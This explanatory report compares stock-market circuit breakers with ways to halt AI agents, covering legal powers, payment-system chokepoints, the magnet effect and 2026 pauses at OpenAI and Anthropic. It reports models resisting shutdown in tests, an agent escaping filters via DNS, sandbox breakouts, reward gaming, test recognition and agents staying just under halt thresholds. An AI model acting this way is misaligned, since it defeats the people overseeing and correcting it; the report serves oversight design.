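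In the United States, the accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. A company that refused to switch off a model would break a promise, but the accord gives no official the power to overrule it. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. It would also have required operators of large computing centres to be able to cut off customers who trained or ran such models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The law California adopted in 2025 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, focus on safety plans and incident reports, and neither creates a power to order an emergency stop.

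The UK has no general AI law, but its financial regulators could do a good deal with their existing powers. The FCA can order a firm it regulates to stop an activity immediately. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can also designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial sector, which lets regulators give it orders directly. A foundation model developer or cloud company could be designated this way.

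For a wider emergency, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations on almost any subject. These lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does. No government used this power in the Act's first twenty years. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed letting ministers give orders to essential services and large data centres when national security was at risk.

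None of these powers takes effect automatically, as a circuit breaker does. The FCA could legally order each of 100 banks to stop a certain kind of AI payment, but someone would have to write the orders, send them and check that each bank had obeyed. To act within minutes, the FCA would have to agree on the order with the banks beforehand and connect it to an automatic signal, as the exchanges have done.

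### What could refuse to carry out an AI's actions

AI agents have no single matching engine, but their actions usually pass through several places where someone else could refuse to carry them out. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so the refusal has to come from outside the model.

| Who refuses | What they can stop | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Every request that customers send to the model on the developer's computers | Models from other developers, and copies that run elsewhere |
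| A cloud company | All the computers a customer rents from it | Computers that the customer owns or rents from someone else |
| A payment system or exchange | Every payment or order sent through it, whichever model is behind it | Harm that happens elsewhere, such as a break-in or a leaked document |

The developer can usually act fastest, because it can refuse requests from thousands of firms at once. But many firms set up their software to switch to another model when the first stops responding. Although this is sensible protection against an ordinary breakdown, during a halt it would move the activity to a model that is still running. Switching may solve the problem if the fault was in the first model, but the new model may continue the same harmful task if the agent has bad instructions or false information.

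A cloud company can stop a model that a customer runs on rented computers, even if the model's developer has no control over it. But the cloud company often can't see what the customer's programs are doing. If it cuts off a bank completely to stop a faulty agent, it may also make the bank's website and payment records unavailable.

Payment systems and exchanges are the closest equivalents to the matching engine. Suppose forged invoices fool AI agents at 100 banks (the numbers here are invented). Seventy of the banks use closed models, which run only on computers under the developers' control. Another 20 run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on rented cloud computers, and 10 run them on their own machines. If all the developers of closed models stop them at once but 30 of the 70 banks automatically switch to an open-weight model, 60 banks will still pay the invoices. If the cloud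 companies also shut down the open-weight models on their computers, at least the 10 banks using their own machines will still pay. The operator of a payment system that all 100 banks use can stop all these payments without knowing anything about the models.

The payment system must be able to tell agents' payments from everyone else's, or it will have to stop those too. Banks could give agents different access keys from human staff, and during a halt the payment system would refuse the agents' keys and accept the others. The key would identify the agent, so the halt wouldn't depend on agents identifying themselves honestly. This works only as long as agents can't get hold of a person's key, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 collected many passwords and keys.

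That attack also shows the limits of relying on payment systems, since it involved no payments. The harm passed through the open internet, where no single organisation could have refused it. OpenAI was in the best position to stop the agents, but took hours to begin after it received an alert. A halt therefore requires people who are ready to act, as well as the ability to reach every copy of a model.

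### Copies that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are the largest gap in a stop enforced by developers. Once a developer publishes a model's files, anyone with suitable computers can run a private copy. The European Commission could order the developer to take down the files, but this would not affect copies already downloaded.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. By Breeden's figures, leading models take about that long to double the length of software task they can complete, so the best open-weight models can probably manage tasks about half as long as the best closed ones. A stop enforced by the closed models' developers could cover the most capable systems, but only for a few months before privately run open-weight models matched the abilities that prompted it.

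Private copies are also useful during a halt, because a bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can continue essential work if a developer withdraws a faulty closed model. Banning these copies would make the halt more complete but remove one of the banks' backups. A better rule would let banks keep the copies but require their payments and orders to pass through the same controls as everyone else's.

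Foreign developers pose a similar problem. A British regulator can't easily force a company in another country to switch off its model, but it can tell British banks not to use the model. It has less influence over a foreign fund that uses the model to trade in London, though the London exchange can refuse the fund's orders. If the fund sells the same shares or a related future in another country, only an agreement between the two countries' exchanges would stop it there.

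Regulators could find many of these gaps by rehearsing an AI halt the way exchanges rehearse theirs. Each bank would receive a test signal, block its agents' keys and report any message it could not process. The rehearsal should also cut off the banks' main model without warning, to see which agents switch to another one. The most useful result would be a count of the agent actions that still went through after the signal, the equivalent of the 4,400 contracts that traded on CME in March 2020.

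## Allowing for participants who foresee the halt

When the threshold for a halt is published, traders can act before the market reaches it. If they rush to sell while they still can, their sales push the price towards the threshold and make the halt more likely, which economists call the magnet effect. A threshold that looks sensible on past data may therefore work badly once traders know about it.

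### Why traders hurry

Subrahmanyam set out the argument in a 1994 paper. A fund that needs cash by the evening would normally spread its sales over the afternoon, because large orders move the price. But if the market is down 6 per cent and trading halts at 7 per cent, the fund may not be able to sell at all, so it sells at once and accepts a worse price.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that selling early costs a fund an extra 0.5 per cent of the value of its shares, and that a halt costs it 5 per cent if it has not yet sold. The fund should sell early if the chance of a halt exceeds 10 per cent. Suppose also that this chance is 5 per cent if no fund sells early, and rises by 0.4 of a percentage point for every 1 per cent of funds that do. If no fund sells early, the chance is too low to give any fund a reason to. But once more than 12.5 per cent of funds have sold early, the chance exceeds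 10 per cent and all the others should sell too, which raises it to 45 per cent.

The same market can therefore stay calm or fall in a rush of selling, depending on what each fund expects the others to do. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares such falls to bank runs and calls circuit breakers "ill-understood and understudied".

The early evidence was mixed. In a laboratory experiment by Ackert, Church and Jayaraman, which Subrahmanyam describes in his review, participants traded faster as the price approached the trigger. McMillan studied price limits on US index futures in October 1989 and found some signs of a magnet effect before the limit was triggered on the 13th, but prices steadied before the limit on the 26th.

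### How the threat of a halt changes prices

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when every investor foresees the halt and responds sensibly. The figures below come from a 2017 draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang.

The model has two groups of investors who trade because they disagree. In the main example, optimists own 90 per cent of the wealth and have the correct forecast. Pessimists own the rest and expect the company's dividend to grow by 2 percentage points less over the day. News moves the expected dividend by about 3 per cent on a typical day. If the share price falls 5 per cent from its opening level, the market closes for the rest of the day.

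Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth:

*S* = 1 / (*w* / *A* + (1 − *w*) / *B*)

Here *w* is the optimists' fraction of wealth, *A* is what the share would be worth if everyone were an optimist, and *B* is what it would be worth if everyone were a pessimist. If *A* is 100, *B* is 98 and *w* is 0.9, the price is 99.8, close to the optimists' valuation.

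The optimists borrow to buy extra shares, and the pessimists bet on a price fall by selling shares they do not own. With these numbers, the model's formula implies that the optimists start the day with roughly $3 of shares for every $1 of their own money. Holding that much is safe only while the market is open, because they can then sell a little whenever the price drops. If the market closes, a large enough fall before it reopens would leave them unable to repay their loans. So they must repay the loans before the market closes and keep only the shares their own money can buy.

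The pessimists have to buy the shares that the optimists sell, and they will pay only what they think the shares are worth. In the example, the price is therefore 98 when trading halts, even though the pessimists own only a tenth of the wealth. Since everyone foresees this drop, the optimists start cutting their holdings before the price reaches the threshold, and the price falls faster.

| | A quarter of the way through the day | Three-quarters of the way through |
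|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in price caused by the circuit breaker | 1.2 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| Daily volatility at the threshold, with the circuit breaker | 6 per cent | 4.5 per cent |
| Daily volatility without it | Just over 3 per cent | 3 per cent |

The effect weakens during the day because the investors disagree about growth over the remaining hours, and those hours run out. Their valuations differ by about 1.5 per cent a quarter of the way through the day and by only 0.5 per cent three-quarters of the way through.

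Higher volatility makes a halt more likely. For a price that moves at random, the chance of falling a distance *d* within a fraction *h* of a day is about 2Φ(−*d* / (*σ*√*h*)), where *σ* is the daily volatility and Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier. If the price is 1 per cent above the threshold, the chance of reaching it within 30 minutes, in a 390-minute trading day, is about 23 per cent when volatility is 3 per cent and 42 per cent when it is 4.5 per cent. The formula is a simplification because it treats volatility as constant, while volatility in the model changes as the price moves.

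The effect is stronger when the pessimists own less. If they owned half the wealth, the normal price in the example would be about 99 and would have to fall only 1 per cent, instead of 1.8, to reach their valuation. Markets are therefore especially sensitive to the threat of closure when nearly everyone is confident and many people have borrowed.

Nobody in the model panics, misreads a price or lacks information, so a halt has almost no problems to fix. The model is therefore little help in judging whether a halt is worth having, and Chen and colleagues present it as a benchmark for the costs. Even so, the circuit breaker makes the largest daily price swings less likely and stops mistaken investors from losing even more on their bets. Its effect on prices can also reverse if the optimists are rich enough to hold all the shares without borrowing, since they then have no loans to repay.

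For the published version, the economists tested the model on trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. According to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached the nearest threshold, and further sharp falls became more likely, as the model predicts. But a market near the threshold has just fallen a long way, and volatility usually rises after large falls even without a circuit breaker. The results are therefore consistent with the model but don't show how much of the rise the circuit breaker caused.

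### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock market. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, fell 5 per cent from the previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it fell 7 per cent, the market closed for the day.

The index reached both thresholds on Monday 4 January, the first day of the rule. After the 15-minute halt, its loss grew from 5 to 7 per cent in only seven minutes of trading. On Thursday 7 January it reached both thresholds again, and the session lasted 30 minutes, including the 15-minute halt. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule that day.

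The thresholds were so close together that a second halt could easily follow the first even if nobody rushed to sell before it. An index that is down 5 per cent needs to fall only about another 2 per cent to be down 7. If it moves at random with a daily volatility of 3 per cent, the chance of that fall in the second half of a trading day is about one in three. The index would have to fall about another 6.5 per cent to get from the first US threshold to the second, and the chance of that under the same assumptions is well under 1 per cent.

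The United States had made the same mistake in 1997. The MWCB Working Group recalls the view at the time that selling after the first halt may have increased because the two thresholds were close together and the second would close the market for the day.

| Episode | First threshold | Second threshold | What the second one did | Time from reopening to the second threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
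| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5 per cent | About 7 per cent | Closed the market for the day | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5 per cent | 7 per cent | Closed the market for the day | 7 minutes |
| US, four days in March 2020 | 7 per cent | 13 per cent | Would have stopped trading for another 15 minutes | Never reached |

China had other problems that week. A survey of manufacturers was weak and the currency was falling. A six-month ban on share sales by large shareholders was also about to expire, so investors expected heavy selling. Chinese investors could not sell shares on the day they bought them, which made buying after the first halt less attractive. After the circuit breaker was withdrawn, the Shanghai market still lost more than 5 per cent on 11 January and more than 6 per cent on 26 January.

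The circuit breaker therefore cannot explain why investors wanted to sell, but it probably explains much of their haste. Intraday data show that Chinese shares tended to fall further as the index approached its thresholds, and that this effect was stronger near the 7 per cent threshold than near the 5 per cent one. The model would predict this difference, because reaching the 7 per cent threshold stopped trading until the next day. Vereckey reports Hui Chen's view that China should have set wider thresholds than the US because its market is normally more volatile.

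The model also suggests how regulators come to set thresholds too tight. If they count how often the market fell 5 per cent before the rule existed, they will underestimate how often it will fall that far afterwards, because the rule makes such falls more likely.

### The evidence from March 2020

The US circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, and several groups have studied what happened around the halts, including the MWCB Working Group and the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global industry body. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* (Li and Yao, 2023) uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change around an event with the change over the same period in a group the event affected less or not at all.

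| Study | What it compared | Before the halts | After the halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MWCB Working Group | The four days with January 2020 and with the other days from 24 February to 1 May | Prices moved much more than usual in the five minutes before each halt | Volatility soon subsided, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes |
| World Federation of Exchanges | Trading before and after each halt, in stocks just inside and just outside the S&P 500 | Traders held back from aggressive trading | Returns steadied, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative |
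| Li and Yao | Changes around the halts, by difference-in-differences | Not the main subject | Volatility and trading costs rose at first, but volume grew and investors bought the stocks that had fallen most |

Li and Yao and the Working Group may disagree about volatility after the halts because they looked at different periods. Li and Yao found a rise immediately after reopening, while the Working Group looked at the rest of the day. The Working Group also gives inconsistent accounts of how far volatility fell. It settled near the level of the surrounding turbulent weeks according to the group's analysis, but near the level of January, when markets were quiet, according to its conclusions. The first claim is more modest and fits the data better.

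The exchanges have an interest in finding that their rule works, and both industry studies reached that conclusion. A bigger problem is that none of the studies can show what would have happened without the halts. The rule stopped every US stock, including those just outside the S&P 500, so none could serve as a comparison. A halt also begins when selling is unusually heavy, so conditions would often improve afterwards even without a halt.

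Four halts are also a small sample, and only one is a useful test of the magnet effect. On 9, 12 and 16 March the index reached the threshold within six minutes of the opening, and on the 16th within about a second. Bad news had already pushed prices down overnight, so traders had little time to rush to sell during regular trading. On 18 March, the market drifted down for about two hours before it halted at 12:56 p.m. In the last few minutes before that halt, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was about as large as in January for most groups of stocks, which does not suggest a rush to sell. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers six countries but still includes only nine halts from that month.

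The Working Group's further argument against a magnet effect was that the index apparently was not tied to either the 7 or the 13 per cent threshold. After the halts it reached lows 8 to 12 per cent down, and on 11 March it fell 6.07 per cent and then turned back. The lows after the halts are weak evidence, because the magnet effect concerns how fast prices approach a threshold. The 11 March case is more relevant, though it is a single day.

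The Federation's finding that traders held back is the most direct evidence against the theory. But it fits another Subrahmanyam paper, from 1997, in which well-informed investors place smaller orders near the threshold because they fear triggering a halt themselves. Some traders may hurry while others hold back, in which case the net effect depends on which group is larger.

Much of the remaining conflict may come from the length of the halt. In the Chen model the market stays closed until the end of the day, as China's did at the 7 per cent threshold. The US halts lasted 15 minutes, or about 4 per cent of a trading day. If the optimists and pessimists disagree by 2 per cent over a full day, they disagree by only about 0.08 per cent over 15 minutes, so the price has much less distance to fall before the market closes. This is a rough extension of the model, but it suggests the same theory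 can predict a strong magnet effect in China and a barely visible one in the United States.

Vereckey reports that Hui Chen saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market neared the threshold in March 2020, and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts. If he is right, the halts did little harm but may not have helped much either.

### Staying just below the threshold

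Some participants respond to a threshold by staying under it, which can be what the designer wants. If a firm sells more slowly to avoid a halt, the market has more time to find buyers. However, Subrahmanyam argued in 1997 that this behavior may hurt other investors. Dealers expect to lose money to well-informed investors, who usually place large orders. If these investors switch to small orders, dealers protect themselves by offering worse prices on small orders too, so ordinary investors pay more.

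With AI agents, staying below a limit is harmless only if the limit measures the harm itself. Suppose a bank's software stops any agent that makes 100 payments a minute. An agent that wrongly pays 99 invoices a minute, at $1,000 each, would never trigger the stop and would lose about $143 million a day. If the limit were 10 payments a minute, an agent paying 9 a minute would lose about $13 million a day. A designer can do the same calculation for any limit by assuming that an agent will stay just under it until someone notices.

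The agent may learn to avoid halts without intending to avoid detection. If every halt interrupts its task and lowers its reward, it may come to favour whatever pace avoids halts, much as the simulated traders in Hall's speech learned to hold back from competing. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to behave this way.

### Setting off a halt on purpose

A participant may also want the halt to happen. The nearest evidence comes from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, where a share could rise by at most 10 per cent a day. This is a price limit rather than a halt, but its threshold is also published. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017) argue in *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* that large investors as a group push shares up to the limit and then profit by selling them the next day.

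Their evidence comes from the records of individual trading accounts. Large investors tended to buy on the day that a share hit the limit and sell the following day. The more they had bought, the more the price later fell back, which suggests that they had pushed it too high. The limit was meant to steady prices, but it gave some investors a reason to destabilise them. Chen, Gao and colleagues also compared trading in shares before and after the exchange moved them to a tighter 5 per cent limit.

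Whether it pays to trigger a halt depends on the gain, the cost and the risk of punishment. For example, two companies might supply AI models to banks, and a false alarm that shuts down the first company's model for a day might bring the second $30 million in business. Suppose causing the alarm would cost the second company $1 million, with a 20 per cent chance of being caught and fined $50 million. The expected cost is 1 + 0.2 × 50 = $11 million, which is less than the gain, so the scheme pays. To deter it, the regulator would have to raise the fine above $145 million or the chance of detection above 58 per cent.

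A sector-wide halt would remove this gain, because it would stop the second company's model too. Narrow stops do less harm when an alarm is false, but they give competitors more reason to cause a false alarm. Wide stops are more attractive to an attacker who only wants to do damage, such as a hostile government, and a fine would not deter one. The trigger for a wide stop therefore has to be hard for any one participant to set off. The S&P 500 works well as a trigger because pushing it down 7 per cent would take enormous sales across hundreds of companies. A count of suspicious transactions between AI agents might not, because one operator could create many agents.

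False alarms can also lead to a weaker rule, as they did after 1997. A company that wanted a looser rule for AI, or an AI agent whose goal would be easier to reach under one, could gain from a few embarrassing halts.

### An AI that knows the rule

Investors needed time to learn how the Chinese circuit breaker worked, and some may have understood it only after the first closure. An AI agent could have information about a published trigger from its first day of use, because developers train foundation models on many public documents, including regulations. Agents built on the same model would then share this information and might draw the same conclusion from it.

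If the funds in the earlier example have different costs, some hurry to sell when the chance of a halt reaches 5 per cent and others at 10 or 20, so the selling builds gradually. If identical agents manage all the funds, they all hurry to sell at the same time. Agents can also sell within seconds of deciding to, which leaves buyers less time to respond.

A long or open-ended halt would make the problem worse. A fund that would lose 5 per cent if caught in a halt should hurry when the chance of one exceeds 10 per cent. If the halt might last for days and cost it 25 per cent, it should hurry at 2 per cent. An AI halt that lasts until engineers find a fault is in this respect closer to China's closure for the day than to the US pause of 15 minutes. If banks expected such a halt, they might tell their agents to make all the week's payments at the first sign of trouble. Regulators could reduce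 the rush by announcing in advance the maximum length of a halt and guaranteeing that essential payments will continue by other means.

The incentive is different for an agent with a harmful objective. If a halt would only delay its work, the agent has a reason to do as much as possible beforehand, so an early warning may increase the harm in the last few minutes before the halt. If the halt would lead people to inspect and correct the agent, it has a stronger reason to stay below the threshold. The same rule could therefore make one agent rush and another appear well behaved.

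Simulations can miss these effects if their agents do not know the rule. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) tests both devices on a market in which some orders are mistakes. The mistaken orders arrive during a fixed period that keeps running while the circuit breaker stops trading, so a halt can use up the time in which mistakes would occur. In one version of the price limit, agents place orders regardless of whether the limit will cancel them. The paper calls this unrealistic, since real investors would place their orders exactly at the limit. An agent that adapts to the rule might likewise hold its mistaken orders until trading reopens.

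A silent trial of an AI indicator has the same weakness. Agents have no reason to hurry or hold back while the indicator cannot stop anything, so the false alarm count from the trial might be wrong as soon as the indicator goes live. It would be safer to introduce the real rule first in a small market or with a mild penalty, and to watch how behaviour changes near the threshold.

### Secret and random thresholds

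If nobody knows where the threshold is, nobody can rush to act just before it is reached or stay just beneath it. But a fixed threshold would not stay secret for long, because participants could narrow it down from each halt and each large fall that did not trigger one. Anyone who knew the number would also have valuable inside information.

A random threshold is harder to learn, because the exchange can choose a new one each day. The table compares three rules for a falling market. Under the third, once the market is down 5 per cent, each further fall of 0.1 percentage points has a 5 per cent chance of causing a halt. All three rules halt the market at an average fall of about 7 per cent.

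| Rule | Chance of a halt in the next 0.1 point when the market is down 5 per cent | When it is down 6.9 per cent | When it is down 8.9 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 7 per cent | None | Certain | The market has already halted |
| Any threshold from 5 to 9 per cent, all equally likely | 2.5 per cent | About 5 per cent | Certain |
| Constant chance beyond 5 per cent | 5 per cent | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |

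The second rule mostly moves the magnet effect from 7 to 9 per cent, because traders know that the halt must come by then. The third has no such point, so traders have no special reason to rush at any one level. But the risk of a halt begins at 5 per cent instead of 7, so nervous investors may start selling earlier, as some did in 1987.

The third rule would also often get the timing of halts wrong. On 11 March 2020, when the index fell 6.07 per cent and recovered without a halt, the rule would have had a 40 per cent chance of stopping trading. On 9 March, when the index fell by as much as 8 per cent, the rule would have had about a 21 per cent chance of not stopping trading. In about one in 13 severe falls, the market would be down 10 per cent before any halt.

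Honest participants would bear much of this burden. A pension fund could no longer count on being able to sell when the market had fallen 6 per cent, and a bank could not design its agents to keep clear of a limit it did not know. Firms would find it harder to check that the regulator had treated them fairly, and might suspect that an unlucky halt was deliberate.

Regulators can avoid some of these problems by hiding only the exact threshold. They could publish the rule for drawing it, the length of the halt and the activities the halt covers. Each morning they could also publish that day's threshold in an encrypted form that nobody could read or change, then release the key after the close. Anyone could then confirm that officials had not moved the threshold during the day.

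Regulators could also trigger halts using a measure that is harder to race towards than a price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a theoretical model that a halt based on volatility produces a weaker magnet effect than one based on a price level. Hui Chen would likewise prefer regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading, according to Vereckey. For AI payments, one sign might be the share of payments that recipients return as mistakes. A rise in that share gives an honest agent no reason to hurry, and a faulty agent can stay below the limit only by making fewer mistakes or by finding victims who do not complain.

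## Using the pause and deciding when to reopen

During a 15-minute market halt, traders compare their records with the exchange's to find out which orders filled and what they now own. They cancel orders that no longer make sense and enter new ones, which the exchange holds without executing. Brokers work out which customers have lost too much and ask them for more cash.

Those minutes matter because they give investors time to meet margin calls and avoid larger forced sales. For example, a hypothetical investor who owns shares worth $65,000 and owes the broker $50,000 has a stake of $15,000, or 23 per cent. If the broker requires 25 per cent, the investor can meet the call by paying $1,250 during the halt. If the investor doesn't pay, the broker has to sell $5,000 worth of shares to pay down the loan, which is four times the missed payment.

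### How an auction finds one price

Trading restarts with a reopening auction, which fills orders at a single price. In this invented example, a stock has paused at $95 and the exchange has collected the following orders.

| Buyers | Sellers |
|---|---|
| 200 shares at any price | 900 shares at any price |
| 300 at $96 or less | 200 at $93 or more |
| 400 at $95 or less | 300 at $94 or more |
| 600 at $94 or less | 400 at $95 or more |
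| 800 at $93 or less | 500 at $96 or more |

For each possible price, the exchange adds up the shares that buyers would buy and the shares that sellers would sell. The smaller total is the number of shares that can trade at that price.

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $96 | 500 | 2,300 | 500 |
| $95 | 900 | 1,800 | 900 |
| $94 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
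| $93 | 2,300 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

The stock reopens at $94 because the most shares can trade at that price. Buyers who would have paid $96 pay $94, and so do buyers who named no price. Orders to buy another 100 shares at $94 stay unfilled until another seller arrives.

If the buyer of 600 shares had not had time to enter an order, the price would have been $93. With that order in place, if a customer had also met a margin call and the broker had therefore cancelled a forced sale of 600 shares, the price would have been $95. Exchanges publish the likely price while orders come in, which helps attract such buyers.

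### The morning of 24 August 2015

Reopening auctions worked badly on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy made US shares fall sharply at the opening. *Equity Market Volatility*, a research note by SEC staff, records that in the first 15 minutes more than 20 per cent of S&P 500 companies hit their lows for the day, at least 10 per cent below the previous close. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), in *US Equity Market Structure*, called the day the first real test of the reforms that followed the flash crash, and thought the market had functioned for most of the day after a chaotic first hour. They worked for BlackRock, which sells many of the funds that had the most trouble.

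Limit up-limit down paused trading 1,278 times that day, in 471 securities. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all the pauses to 327 exchange-traded products, but 327 is probably the number of such products among the 471 securities.

An exchange-traded fund is a basket of shares that trades as a single share. Arbitrageurs normally keep its price close to the value of the basket. That morning many of the underlying shares had opened late or were paused, so arbitrageurs could not value the basket or sell the shares in it, and many did not trade. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down 26 per cent at its low, while the index was never down more than about 5.3 per cent. Even allowing for out-of-date prices in the index, the fund was selling for far less than the shares it held were worth.

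The pauses then slowed the recovery. For example, a fund worth $95 might have fallen to $70 with a price band of 10 per cent. If each auction reopened it at the edge of the band, it could rise to $77, then $84.70, then $93.17, with a pause of at least five minutes at each step. Some auctions also had narrow limits on the reopening price, so a fund could restart with many sell orders still unfilled and reach the edge of its band again almost immediately.

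The exchanges changed the rules over the next two years. If a stock's listing exchange opens without a trade, the band now starts from the previous day's close instead of the midpoint of quotes that may be absurd. Other exchanges must wait until the listing exchange has reopened the stock. The reopening auction also now has a price limit, so a stock that paused at $95 can at first reopen no lower than about $90. If the orders would produce a lower price, or would leave some sellers who named no price unfilled, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and lowers the limit by roughly another 5 per cent. The invented stock above would reopen at once at $94. If its orders had matched at $88, it would have waited five minutes longer.

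### What the clock assumes

Under the market-wide circuit breaker, trading resumes after 15 minutes whether or not anyone knows why prices fell. The single-stock auction checks only whether buyers and sellers can agree on a price, and because the limit keeps moving, nearly any price eventually passes. Even a stock whose orders matched at $50 would reopen after about an hour.

Markets can reopen after a set time because they expect the pressure to fade as sellers finish, buyers arrive and brokers collect their money. There is no similar reason to expect a persistent AI malfunction to fade during a pause. OpenAI has described a model built for long tasks that often kept trying to get around the limits of its test environment, in situations where earlier models would have stopped and reported back.

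Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an incident of 20 September 2026 that shows the same behaviour step by step. OpenAI was training an agent to answer a research question from a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. When its search tool returned useless results, the agent tried other search engines, then looked for the answer in a published test that seemed to be the question's likely source. The company's filter blocked its attempt to contact an outside chatbot directly. It then found that DNS, the system for looking up internet addresses, could reach the outside world, and used it to pass its questions to a chatbot. The first attempts failed, so it lengthened its waiting time from 6 seconds to 19 and got a reply. A 15-minute halt between any two of these steps would not have changed the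 outcome.

For a failure like this, a pause is useful only for the work people do during it. They have to withdraw the agent's access, find the fault and repair it. They should withdraw access immediately, since that takes minutes and diagnosis can take weeks. The restart then depends on evidence that the work succeeded.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

The closest examples are stops that two AI developers imposed on their own research. Most involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success.

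| What stopped | For how long | What permitted the restart |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, after the July attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements for the run |
| All training, testing and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models, after 20 September | Until 1 October | Repairs, and new attempts to break out of the repaired system |
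| Outside cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's unreleased models | Several weeks, ending by 31 August | New rules that testers had to accept |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, and longer for some | A monitor that detects escape attempts, and manual review for some environments |
| All changes to Anthropic's training environments, from April | About a month | A new certificate for each repaired environment |

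Each of these stops bound a single company rather than the sector, and most left part of that company's work running. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued in August while the largest were paused.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company resumed work after its first pause. Immediately after the July attack, it halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately. Some work resumed under the new controls, and some needed more changes. The company gave safety research high priority, which makes sense because that research might find the fault. The new monitoring used computing power equal to about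 20 per cent of what the monitored models used.

On 18 August OpenAI said it was holding the largest run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. The agent described above escaped 23 days later. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades had proved insufficient.

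The response had also failed. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a monitor detected the connection after about 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, staff were unsure whether to stop it, and it continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI later found other cases of agents reaching the outside through DNS, some of which the monitors had rated too low. In some of these cases, reviewers had assumed that an agent had not reached the outside because it had not found its answer.

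OpenAI decided to end the second stop only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own system further. It set teams of agents to try to break out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found a weakness in almost every service that still had outside connections for tasks such as keeping logs and checking passwords. They also escaped from sandboxes, which are sealed environments for running untrusted code, and found ways to message agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

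OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports the company's count of 11 days, which evidently starts from the incident. OpenAI did not announce the wider pause until 25 September, so that pause may have lasted less than a week.

OpenAI restarted with a restriction. It now trains its most advanced models on stored web pages and simulated websites, with no live internet access, and this was still its policy in November. In effect, the company closed off more ways out without claiming that its models had stopped looking for them. It said it would restore access only when its safeguards were good enough. It also abandoned the model that had escaped and planned a fresh training run. That was sensible because the original training had already penalised the behaviour correctly without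 preventing it, so more of the same training would have been poor evidence of a repair.

Anthropic had used a milder version of the same remedy in February, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After noticing that a model in training had learned to game its rewards, it discarded three days of training and resumed from a copy saved before the behavior appeared, with corrected tasks.

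In April Anthropic froze its training environments, the simulated settings where a model practises, because staff were adding them faster than they could check them. During the freeze they flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and recertified before it could return. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some faulty environments stayed in use too long.

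The summer stops followed three incidents in which Anthropic's models gained access to real computer systems during security tests. Testers who want to resume must now let the model try to escape from its sandbox, under close supervision, before the real test. They must also check that the task can be solved, since an agent given an impossible task tends to look for other ways to complete it.

### Models that recognise a test

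A developer can check its barriers more easily than its models. If a team of agents breaks out of a sandbox, the sandbox has a hole, whether or not the agents detected signs that they were being watched. To check a repaired model, the developer has to watch how it behaves, and the model may behave better when it detects such signs.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues used 1,000 prompts and transcripts to measure how well models can tell tests from real use. Their results imply that the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would correctly pick the test from a random pair of one test and one real interaction about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Models recognised tests more easily when acting as agents than when chatting.

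In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. They trained a model called o3 not to take covert actions, such as withholding information from its user, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and it acted covertly less often in those cases, so part of the improvement may have come from recognition. Newer models are probably better at recognising tests than the ones in either study.

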